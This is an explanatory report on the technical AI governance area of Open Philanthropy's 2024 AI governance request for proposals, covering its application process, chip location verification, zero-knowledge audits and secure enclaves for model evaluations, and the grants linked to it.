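# Technical AI governance in Open Philanthropy's AI governance request for proposals

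## What did the request for proposals ask for, and how did it work?

Technical AI governance is technical work that helps people govern artificial intelligence. Some of it answers questions that a regulator or company has to settle before choosing a rule, such as how much computing power a dangerous model would need. The rest produces tools that make a rule workable. For example, a government that wants to limit the largest AI training runs needs a way to find out who is running them. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, listed technical AI governance first among the six subject areas of a request for proposals (RFP), a public invitation to apply for funding. The RFP stayed open for about eighteen months.

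### The funder and the life of the RFP

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. Its staff research causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that other donors accounted for about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a change it presented as part of a plan to work with many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

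The RFP was the first from Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team. Julian Hazell (2024), a member of the team, announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 July 2024 in *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. The team hoped to keep the application form open indefinitely but did not know how many people would apply. On 16 October 2024, Open Philanthropy updated its *Request for proposals* to say that the number of applications had overwhelmed the staff. The team kept the form open but became more selective. Staff would still read every submission, but would now reject some that they would earlier have invited to the next stage.

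Coefficient Giving closed the RFP on 25 January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, the reason was again staff time, more of which the funder wanted to spend on finding and filling critical gaps on its own initiative. It expected its AI governance giving to keep growing in 2026 and thought further AI governance RFPs likely, but set no date. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, explained the decision more bluntly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). The team wanted to decide for itself which organisations the field lacked, recruit a founder for each and help the founder start. That takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so the team closed the RFP, though Muehlhauser would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

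Some readers doubted that staff time was as hard a limit as this implies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, replied that five well-known organisations could each make good use of an extra $10 million, so he found it hard to see why a shortage of investigators should leave money unspent. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate grants less thoroughly. Muehlhauser answered Alexander that some such organisations were waiting in a queue, some were looking for other donors, and some could spend more but not well enough to meet the funder's bar. Coefficient Giving has since moved some way towards the second suggestion, though too late to affect the RFP. By September 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

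### What counted as technical AI governance

The six subject areas were technical AI governance, government policy development, frontier company policy (the practices of the leading AI developers), international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. In every area, Open Philanthropy wanted only work that could help people understand or reduce catastrophic risks from AI, such as the misuse of advanced systems to make biological weapons or the loss of human control over autonomous ones. Even a highly technical proposal on bias in hiring software, for example, would have been out of scope.

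The definition of the technical area has two parts. The first covers developing and vetting "technical mechanisms that improve the efficacy or feasibility of AI governance interventions". Including vetting makes the definition much broader, since a team that tested a proposed lock on AI chips and broke it would fit it without building anything usable. Elsewhere in the RFP, Open Philanthropy's examples of useful research include an argument that a current policy proposal would be "unfeasible or unwise" to implement.

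The second half is "answering technical questions that can inform governance decisions". The first example in the RFP's list of sample research is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which studies how the computing power used to train notable AI systems has grown. A legislator who wants to regulate every model above some threshold of computing power needs this kind of data to decide where to set the threshold.

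Five examples follow the definition:

- compute governance, which means using control over, or knowledge of, AI chips and data centres to govern AI development;
- model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do;
- technical safety and security standards for AI developers, meaning requirements precise enough for a company to follow and for someone else to check;
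- cybersecurity for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever copies them run it;
- privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms, with which a developer can show outsiders a fact about its systems without handing over its secrets.

This text doesn't use the terms "hardware-enabled mechanism" or "verification", but it covers both indirectly. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a change to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that helps verify or limit how people use them. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, a chip or a training run without relying on the word of the party that makes it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are a branch of compute governance, and a good deal of verification work fits under privacy-preserving transparency. The clearest evidence is further down the page, where the seven samples of research include *Secure,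 Governable Chips*, a report on building security features into AI chips so that governments can manage the risks. Someone with a chip project therefore had good grounds to think it eligible, though the RFP didn't say so explicitly.

Model evaluations appear under both technical AI governance and frontier company policy. The latter also includes third-party audits and "red lines" for scaling up models. A new test probably belonged to the technical area, and a policy on when a company must run it to frontier company policy. The distinction mattered little, because a project could span several areas.

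The boundary with Open Philanthropy's other programmes mattered more, because it did not want applications that better suited another of its active AI RFPs. By spring 2025 these included one on technical AI safety. That RFP covered 21 research areas and aimed to make AI systems more trustworthy and rule-following, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. A researcher with a new way of testing models for dangerous behaviour could plausibly have applied to either.

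### A chip-verification project in the application process

Suppose hardware engineers at a university want to build a device that lets an inspector confirm that a data centre's AI chips weren't used in an undeclared training run. They would start by submitting a short form called an expression of interest (EOI). Open Philanthropy advised spending no more than an hour on it, assuming the applicants already had a plan.

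On the form, the engineers choose "research project" from four proposal types. The others were training or mentorship programmes, general support for an existing organisation (money to spend as it chooses), and other projects. Examples of other projects also included technical work, such as bug bounties for AI cybersecurity and tools for monitoring what AI systems can do. The engineers also decide whether Open Philanthropy staff may show their application to other donors. More than twenty philanthropists had asked to hear about such opportunities, and Open Philanthropy told applicants that agreeing to this made funding substantially more likely.

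Applicants could expect an answer to their expression of interest (EOI) within three weeks, and usually within one. Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most EOIs, so rejected applicants would probably never learn why. Successful applicants typically wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks for a response. A staff member then investigated the grant, discussing the plan with the team, possibly reshaping it with them, and working out a final budget. Outside advisers might also read the application. Open Philanthropy paid out grants only after legal checks were complete.

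The engineers spend three to seven hours on forms before the investigation begins, which is very little for a grant that could be worth millions of dollars. The waiting times are targets, and Open Philanthropy set them before it knew how many people would apply.

Staff judged applications "holistically", with no published weights, and named six main considerations. The first three carried most of the EOI stage.

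*Theory of change* is probably the hardest criterion for a verification project. The engineers have to explain how their device makes a catastrophe less likely, but that depends on governments agreeing on a limit and chip owners letting inspectors in, which the engineers can't control. Their best answer may be that no state will sign a limit it cannot check, so the device has to exist before the agreement does. *Track record* covers whether they have managed something similar before. If they have published on chip security but never on policy, a named adviser who knows arms control would help. For *strategic judgment*, a vaguer criterion, Open Philanthropy wanted people who decide well under uncertainty, explain their reasoning openly and consider how much is at stake. The engineers might explain why they chose a device for inspectors over, for instance, a change to the chip itself.

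The full proposal also covers *project risks*. A verification device could leak a company's trade secrets, or give false assurance to a government that trusts it too much. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to pick out the risks that matter and say how they would trade them off, rather than list everything that might go wrong. *Cost-effectiveness* includes the burden on other people, which could be large for this project because somebody at a chipmaker or a data centre would have to give time and access.

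The only figures appear under the sixth consideration, *scale*. Open Philanthropy typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one to two years, or $200,000 to $4 million in total. It would then consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, and might add a "top up" before the grant ended if early results were clear. There was no maximum. The preferred range is enough for a laboratory demonstration on existing chips but not for designing and manufacturing a new advanced chip, so it steered hardware work towards prototypes and studies.

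The RFP gives no budget, either overall or for the technical area, and no target number of awards. Open Philanthropy intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, any proposal that cleared its general bar. For its technical AI safety RFP, by contrast, Berger gave a figure of at least $40 million. Without a comparable figure, outsiders cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy spent more or less on technical AI governance than it had planned.

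### Whom the rules favoured

These rules best suited a researcher at a university or think tank who had a publication record, a clearly bounded question and a budget of at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year. For research projects, Open Philanthropy generally preferred people who worked at, or closely with, an established research institution. Independent researchers and people without a record could apply, but they needed an unusually promising and well-defined project. Open Philanthropy also told applicants that familiarity with its broad outlook on AI would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

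Open Philanthropy was willing to make restricted grants to projects inside for-profit companies but expected to do so rarely, for logistical reasons. This matters for chips because people in industry hold much of the knowledge of how to design secure ones. General support was available only to American charities and social welfare organisations and to the foreign equivalents of charities, and the standard for it was higher than for project grants. Proposals to found an organisation with several lines of work were typically out of scope, though a new organisation built around one focused project might be in scope. Open Philanthropy advised applicants with projects below $200,000 a year to try other funders first. Applicants from any country were eligible, with extra checks for organisations that US law does not recognise as charities.

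The RFP had drawn more strong applications than the staff could handle, but in December 2025, while it was still open, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that the funder had not received promising applications for most of the activities it wanted to see. His examples included technologies for verifying international AI treaties, and software that would let almost the entire development and deployment of a frontier model run in a confidential computing environment, where the operator of the machine cannot read the data. Both fit the RFP's definition of technical AI governance, its first subject area.

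It is hard to tell how far the rules were to blame. Very few people can do this work, and industry pays them well. The funder was also short of expertise. Berger conceded in March 2025 that it had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for AI information security, which had lacked a clear internal owner in recent years. A strong proposal on protecting model weights may therefore have gone to staff who did not specialise in the subject. Still, the preference for established institutions and the reluctance to fund broad new organisations cannot have helped in a field with few institutions to join. The funder reversed that preference in its next public invitation. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, seeks founders of new AI safety initiatives.

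## How do the techniques that the area covers work?

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for governing AI through hardware because a chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. Their report came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

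Few companies can make the chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies much of the equipment that TSMC needs. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a rule that applied only to those would not affect phones, cars or gaming computers. A leading developer would find it hard to train a system in secret, because it may need more than 100,000 of these chips in a data centre that costs billions of dollars.

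This may not last, because developers are learning to spread training across several smaller sites, and cheaper hardware may one day be enough to train a dangerous model. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken methods that measure a training run more than methods that locate a chip. They also warn that redesigning a chip can take several years, while manufacturers keep selling chips with no mechanism. They therefore favour methods that work on existing chips, perhaps through a software update.

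### Chip location verification

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. To check whether a chip is still with its buyer in Malaysia, an official could time a signal, which is much harder to fake than a GPS position. GPS signals also may not reach the inside of a data centre, and faking them costs as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

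Suppose the buyer says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Somebody the regulator trusts runs a "landmark" server there. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret that no other chip holds, and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which is in a registry. The number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old reply.

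Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the signal went through optical fibre, where light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, the limit is about 1,000 km. Either limit is enough for a server in Kuala Lumpur to rule out China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back in under a millisecond.

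Congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all lengthen the delay, and a dishonest owner can lengthen it too. But extra delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that a regulator can assume the worst about a chip that responds too slowly.

The guarantee weakens if the regulator wants a tighter estimate than the physical limit provides. Internet traffic typically has an effective speed of around four-ninths of the speed of light, or 133 km per millisecond. A system calibrated to that speed would put a chip that answers in 10 ms about 670 km away, but an owner with a private, direct fibre line could match that response time from 1,000 km. Measurements from many servers make this deception harder, because the owner has to produce consistent false delays for all of them. They also narrow the location,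 since the chip must lie where the circles around the servers overlap. IAPS estimated the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, which is poor compared with GPS but often enough to identify a country.

All of this depends on the private key staying on the chip, because the server locates whatever device signed the reply. If the owner could copy the key to another device in Kuala Lumpur, that device would pass every test while the real chip worked in China. The key therefore has to stay secret even from the owner, who has physical access to the chip, whereas most chip security protects owners from outsiders. NVIDIA fuses a signing key into each Blackwell chip during manufacture and keeps it out of reach of the software, the firmware and the host computer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), are less confident that keys will stay secure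 when an adversary has physical access. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

A successful check shows only that a device with the right key was within a certain distance at a certain moment, not what the chip was computing or who was renting it over the internet. If a smuggled chip never responds, the check can't locate it, although the lack of response is a reason to send an inspector. There can also be a legitimate reason for chips not to respond, because some of the most secure data centres have no internet connection.

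Two years ago, chip location verification was a proposal. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) carried a Reuters report that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated such a feature as optional software for its customers. The software estimated a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool with which customers can verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a serious deployment, but a single leading developer may use about that many chips to train one model.

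Infeasibility is no longer much of an argument against chip tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

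Whether the method is worth its cost is less settled. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They expect a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and think that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. They would use it to generate leads for physical inspections, and they want a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A system that relies on NVIDIA's servers doesn't meet that condition, because NVIDIA sells the chips that it would be checking.

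### Zero-knowledge proofs for audits

A regulator can't learn anything about a model from the location of the chip it runs on. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons. The company won't release the weights, and the regulator has little reason to accept a score that the company calculated itself. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could use one to convince the regulator that the score is real while keeping the weights secret.

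*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for auditing small models without revealing their weights or training data. It comes from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, which has received Open Philanthropy funding. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string computed from them that would be different if any weight were later changed. Nobody can recover the weights from this string. The company commits to its training data in the same way and proves that training on those data produced those weights.

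The auditor chooses a test only after the company has committed to the weights, so the company can't adjust the model to do well on it. The company runs the test in private and publishes the result with a second proof that the calculation was correct and used the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the company.

To make such a proof, the company's software writes the whole calculation as a grid of whole numbers that must satisfy certain equations. This is awkward for neural networks, which depend on fractions. Even division needs a workaround. To prove that *b* is *a* divided by *c*, rounded down, the software shows that

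*a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, where *r* is at least 0 and less than *c*.

Eleven divided by four, for example, gives 11 = 2 × 4 + 3, so the answer is 2. The true value is 2.75, and training adjusts weights in such small steps that errors of this kind add up. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues switched to an equation that rounds to the nearest whole number:

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, where *r* is at least 0 and less than 2*c*.

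Now 26 = 8 × 3 + 2, and the answer is 3. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, this change alone improved accuracy by about 10 to 11 percentage points.

The proofs take far longer to make than to check. The largest model in the timing tests was a version of MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for a phone, with roughly 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the faster rate, proving a single pass through a training set of 1,020 flower photographs would take more than 13 hours.

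Audits of a finished model cost less. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost at $108 for checking that none of the flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's images. For a small film recommender, testing whether the system was suppressing a particular film cost $10.59, or 42 cents for a rougher answer. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how the recommendations would change if the inputs did, which required proving the training twice. These costs are low by the standards of corporate auditing, but the models were very small.

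Despite progress since then, a regulator could not rely on the technique for a frontier model today. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer methods that combine the proofs of many training steps more efficiently, which is necessary for anything beyond toy examples. But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), making a proof still took too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of weights, thousands of times as many as MobileNet has.

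Even fast proofs would have weaknesses. A valid proof shows that the score was computed correctly, but the score is meaningless if the auditor's questions about weapons are too easy or miss the dangerous ones. ZkAudit also does not protect against somebody who has planted harmful examples in the training data, and it reveals the model's architecture, which some companies would rather hide. To show that customers are using the model whose weights it committed to, the company would also have to attach a proof to each answer it sells.

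A further problem with safety testing is that the company runs the test and therefore sees the questions. This does not harm the current audit, but the company could train its next model on those questions.

### Secure enclaves for evaluations

A secure enclave hides the questions as well as the weights. It is a protected part of a processor that runs code on data which the machine's operator cannot read. An evaluation inside one could go as follows:

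1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the evaluator's questions to the model and report a score.
2. The machine loads the program, and the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded and what hardware it is. Engineers call this step attestation.
3. Both parties check the statement. Only then does the developer send the key that decrypts the weights, and the evaluator the key that decrypts the questions.
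4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
5. The score comes out with another signature, which ties it to that model and that program.

O'Gara and colleagues value this arrangement because it protects the developer's trade secrets and stops the developer from gaming the evaluation. However, as with a zero-knowledge proof, the signature confirms only which program ran, not whether the test was a good one. The parties also have to agree on exactly what the enclave outputs, because an evaluator who could see every answer in full would learn far more about the model than one who received a single number.

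An enclave's main advantage is speed. It runs the model in the ordinary way, with some extra work for encryption, so it takes closer to the computation of a normal evaluation than of a proof. The overhead can still be too much for some uses, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a separate security chip might sometimes be enough, without slowing the main one. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip when they wrote, had dedicated hardware for this kind of protection, but only on one chip at a time. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems extend it to as many as eight connected chips. Eight chips are enough to run many large models for a test, but far too few to train a frontier model, which is part of what Muehlhauser wanted to do inside a confidential environment.

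Enclaves are faster than zero-knowledge proofs but require more trust in the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics that outsiders can examine, whereas a user of an enclave has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip correctly and guarded its signing keys, and that whoever has the machine has not broken into it. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in existing enclaves, and O'Gara and colleagues say that their physical protection was never meant to stop a hostile operator with unsupervised access. Whether an enclave is suitable therefore depends heavily on who hosts the machine. A developer and an evaluator who both trust a third company's data centre can probably use today's enclaves, but two rival governments probably can't.

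*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares the two methods and similarly favours zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must rely only on cryptography, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. For now, only enclaves are fast enough for frontier models.

### Back doors and surveillance

The main objection to hardware mechanisms is that they give someone other than the owner some control over the machine. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) argues that building a remote off-switch into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who took control of the switch could shut down hospitals' scanners or air-traffic systems. It compares such a switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

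Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with legal authority. Researchers found serious flaws in it, the public distrusted it, and it never caught on. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on hardware mechanisms, cite the same case as a warning. They also worry that a government could use the information to watch its citizens, that a central store of it would attract spies, and that developers who feared leaks might race harder to stay ahead.

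Defenders answer that a mechanism need not reveal much or control anything. Timing a chip's reply gives its rough distance without exposing any of the data on it. IAPS describes the technique as a way for owners to make verifiable claims, not to monitor owners. O'Gara and colleagues would limit any mechanism to the most powerful chips, publish its design so that owners could see what it sends, and share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund notes in *The Chip Security Act* that the location bill's text rules out reading it as a demand for kill switches.

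This reply is convincing for location checks and enclaves. NVIDIA's own essay exempts optional software that the user controls, and an enclave keeps the evaluator from seeing the model. But NVIDIA's tool will soon stop being optional for some of its customers.

The objection is much stronger against offline licensing, another mechanism in O'Gara and colleagues' report. A licensed chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop or slow down until its owner got a new licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some processors, but a regulator that could refuse to renew a chip's licence would have something very close to NVIDIA's kill switch.

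Addressing the privacy half of the objection can also make the control half worse. If a chip enforces a rule by itself, it need not report anything to a government, which reduces surveillance but increases control. O'Gara and colleagues' best answer to the problem of control is to make chips reject any change to the rules unless several countries have approved it. No single government could then turn a location check into an off-switch, but the countries would first have to agree on who holds the keys.

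## Which grants were made, and which came from the call?

The clearest example of a technical grant from the RFP is the one to Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois, which built ZkAudit. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $615,000 over two years for Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs in third-party evaluations of AI models. It wrote that the money came "via a request for proposals for projects related to the responsible governance of AI". Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* reproduces this grant description, and the amount matches Open Philanthropy's own published list of grants.

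Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* includes the same sentence about an April 2025 grant to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Carnegie received $443,732 over two years for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. The sentence names the RFP but not the subject area, so readers have to infer the area from the grant's purpose. Carnegie's project clearly belongs under international governance.

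The sentence may also appear with other grants, so technical AI governance received at least $615,000 through the RFP. The maximum is much harder to establish.

### Grants with no credit to the RFP

Most of the large grants on these subjects have no such sentence in their descriptions. This is some evidence that they came by another route, because Open Philanthropy seems to have usually credited its RFPs. It credited a separate one, on benchmarks for AI agents, in several grant descriptions. The sentence is also missing for a large grant to Oxford in March 2025, the month between the Illinois and Carnegie awards, when staff were evidently using it for other grants.

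A missing credit doesn't prove that a grant came from outside the call, since someone may have left the sentence out. Earlier funding doesn't settle the question either. Open Philanthropy had already funded the recipients of both credited grants, Illinois in December 2024 and Carnegie in March 2022, even though existing grantees might be expected to go straight to their contacts there.

Size is a slightly better clue to whether a grant came from the call. The Illinois grant averages about $308,000 a year and Carnegie's about $222,000, both near the bottom of the RFP's preferred range. A grant of several million dollars a year probably didn't start with the call's one-hour form. But the range was only a preference and didn't apply to renewals.

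The public record is also incomplete. Hazell told applicants that another donor, instead of Good Ventures, might fund a strong application. Open Philanthropy generally leaves such grants out of its database because, Berger explained, it didn't want to take undue credit for those donors' work or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. A successful applicant funded by another donor may therefore have no grant page. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the database was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work and that he might retire it, since it almost entirely duplicated Good Ventures' own.

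People outside Open Philanthropy can't tell how large this gap is for AI governance, because other donors' 15% share of the 2024 total covers all causes. Grant pages also appear some time after the award, so the record is probably least complete for grants to people who applied shortly before the RFP closed in January 2026.

### Grants on the same subjects

The table lists the two credited grants alongside others relevant to technical AI governance. "None" means the funder's description of the grant doesn't mention an RFP.

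| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | RFP credited | Amount published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois | $615,000 | Zero-knowledge proofs for third-party evaluations | AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Endowment | $443,732 | International AI governance and frontier AI companies | AI governance | Good Ventures |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 | General support | None | Good Ventures |
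| OpenMined | $10,943,400 | Secure enclaves for evaluations of frontier models | None | Good Ventures |
| RAND | $6,000,000 | At the chief executive's discretion | None | Open Philanthropy |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | New technical AI governance programme | None | Good Ventures |
| Blavatnik School, Oxford | $264,666 | Securing AI systems against cyber theft | None | Open Philanthropy |
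| AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | AI standards and risk management frameworks | None | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $240,597 | Export controls on AI chips | Unclear | Open Philanthropy |

The grants to OpenMined and the Oxford Martin initiative are the easiest to classify by subject. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with data its users cannot see, received its grant for two years of work on enclaves. The Oxford grant runs for four years and pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. The two grants total about $16.4 million, roughly 27 times the Illinois grant.

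Neither OpenMined's grant nor Oxford's looks much like a product of the RFP. OpenMined's renewed support from September 2023 and comes to almost $5.5 million a year. Oxford's annual amount is within the preferred range, but the grant lasts twice as long as the RFP's preferred maximum for a first grant, and its total is also higher. It created a research programme at an established university, which a funder and a grantee usually plan together over many conversations.

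The two largest remaining grants are only partly technical, so counting either in full would exaggerate how much went to technical work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the 2024 report on locating chips, received general support in April 2025. It works on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance, and can divide the money among them as it likes. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, could also choose how to use its grant, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, assigned the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

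The AI Standards Lab is the most likely of the uncredited recipients to have come through the RFP. Technical safety and security standards were one of the five examples in the RFP's definition of technical AI governance, and the lab's $200,000 grant matched the bottom of the preferred range. But Open Philanthropy's two-sentence description of the grant covers only its purpose and focus area and doesn't mention an RFP.

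It is unclear whether the grant to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, came from the RFP. Open Philanthropy's list gives the grant's title and amount but not its origin, and the institute's announcement, *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), thanks the funder without mentioning an RFP. The institute set out to investigate why companies fail to comply with export controls on AI chips and to design an enforcement programme that several US agencies could run together. It has since published Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), which draws on working-group discussions about how officials carry out and enforce the controls. The project is compute governance, but it is closer to policy analysis than to engineering, so even if the money did come from the RFP, it might have fallen under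 government policy development.

The Blavatnik School's project, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin, is the only grant in the table specifically for protecting AI systems from theft. The grant is small, given that Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow on this subject. In March 2025, however, Berger said it had made a number of grants on AI information security.

### What OpenMined, Oxford and Illinois have produced

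OpenMined has the most concrete result. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used OpenMined's PySyft software to try out an evaluation inside an enclave. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial ran on NVIDIA H100 chips, with the open-source model GPT-2 standing in for Anthropic's own. The questions came from a public biology dataset, so the trial tested the procedure without putting either side's confidential material at risk.

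OpenMined has since repeated the exercise with model weights and prompts that really were secret. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI, ran the first with unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran the second with its own prompts. Each side used PySyft to submit its code and files, approve the other's and run the test. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

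This is a real advance on the 2024 trial, and OpenMined credits several years of support from Coefficient Giving with bringing the work from early prototypes to this point. It also thanks Google, Microsoft, Meta and others for early funding, so the 2025 grant doesn't account for all of the progress.

An important limitation of the pilot was that the enclaves ran on Google Cloud, and Google owns Google DeepMind. The evaluators were therefore relying on the hardware to keep their prompts from Google DeepMind while its parent company ran the machines. A sceptical evaluator would want a neutral host. Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, and testing the largest models would be more demanding.

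The work may also be used in official testing. The US standards agency NIST has announced a collaboration that will use PySyft for AI evaluations and inform voluntary standards.

The Oxford grant's most direct result is new researchers. By November 2025 the initiative had welcomed seven new doctoral students to its technical AI governance programme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). It had also hired two postdoctoral researchers, one with a doctorate on random graphs and the other on quantum networks. Few people already specialise in technical AI governance, so recruiting mathematicians is a sensible way to find more. Nobody will know for several years whether they stay in the field.

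The initiative also ran a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop received 80 submissions and accepted 64 as posters. The subject evidently has an academic audience, but such a high acceptance rate is little evidence of quality. The initiative also produced *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by Ben Harack, a doctoral affiliate. It analyses several agreements that states might make about AI and how they could check each other's compliance. Both the workshop and the report appeared within months of the March 2025 grant, and the report in particular must have drawn on earlier work, so the new students are much better evidence of what the grant paid for.

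The results of the Illinois grant are harder to identify. The ZkAudit paper came out in 2024, before the award, so it helps explain why Open Philanthropy backed Kang but can't count as a result. Later papers from the group will be hard to attribute to one funder. In March 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, chose a project of Kang's as one of 27 in a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety, as Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy was also funding other research by Kang, on quite different terms.

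### Evaluation money from other teams

Kang's other Open Philanthropy grants include $800,000 for a set of tasks that measure how well AI agents can hack. An agent here is a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The project would also have fitted the governance RFP, but Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois Foundation — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* attributes the grant to the RFP on benchmarks for agents. A third grant to Kang, of $680,000, was for research on AI benchmarks. The three grants are on closely related subjects and total about $2.1 million, less than a third of which can be traced to the governance RFP.

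In 2024 Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for agents, according to Berger. That year the organisation committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research projects.

Two of the larger benchmark grants also concerned cyberattacks. Percy Liang's group at Stanford received $2,937,000 to measure agents' cybersecurity capabilities, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. A New York University team working with New Foundry received $2,077,350 for a similar purpose, according to Open Philanthropy's *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Three teams were therefore building tests of roughly the same ability. This overlap can be useful because benchmarks go out of date quickly and a regulator has more reason to believe a finding that several tests agree on.

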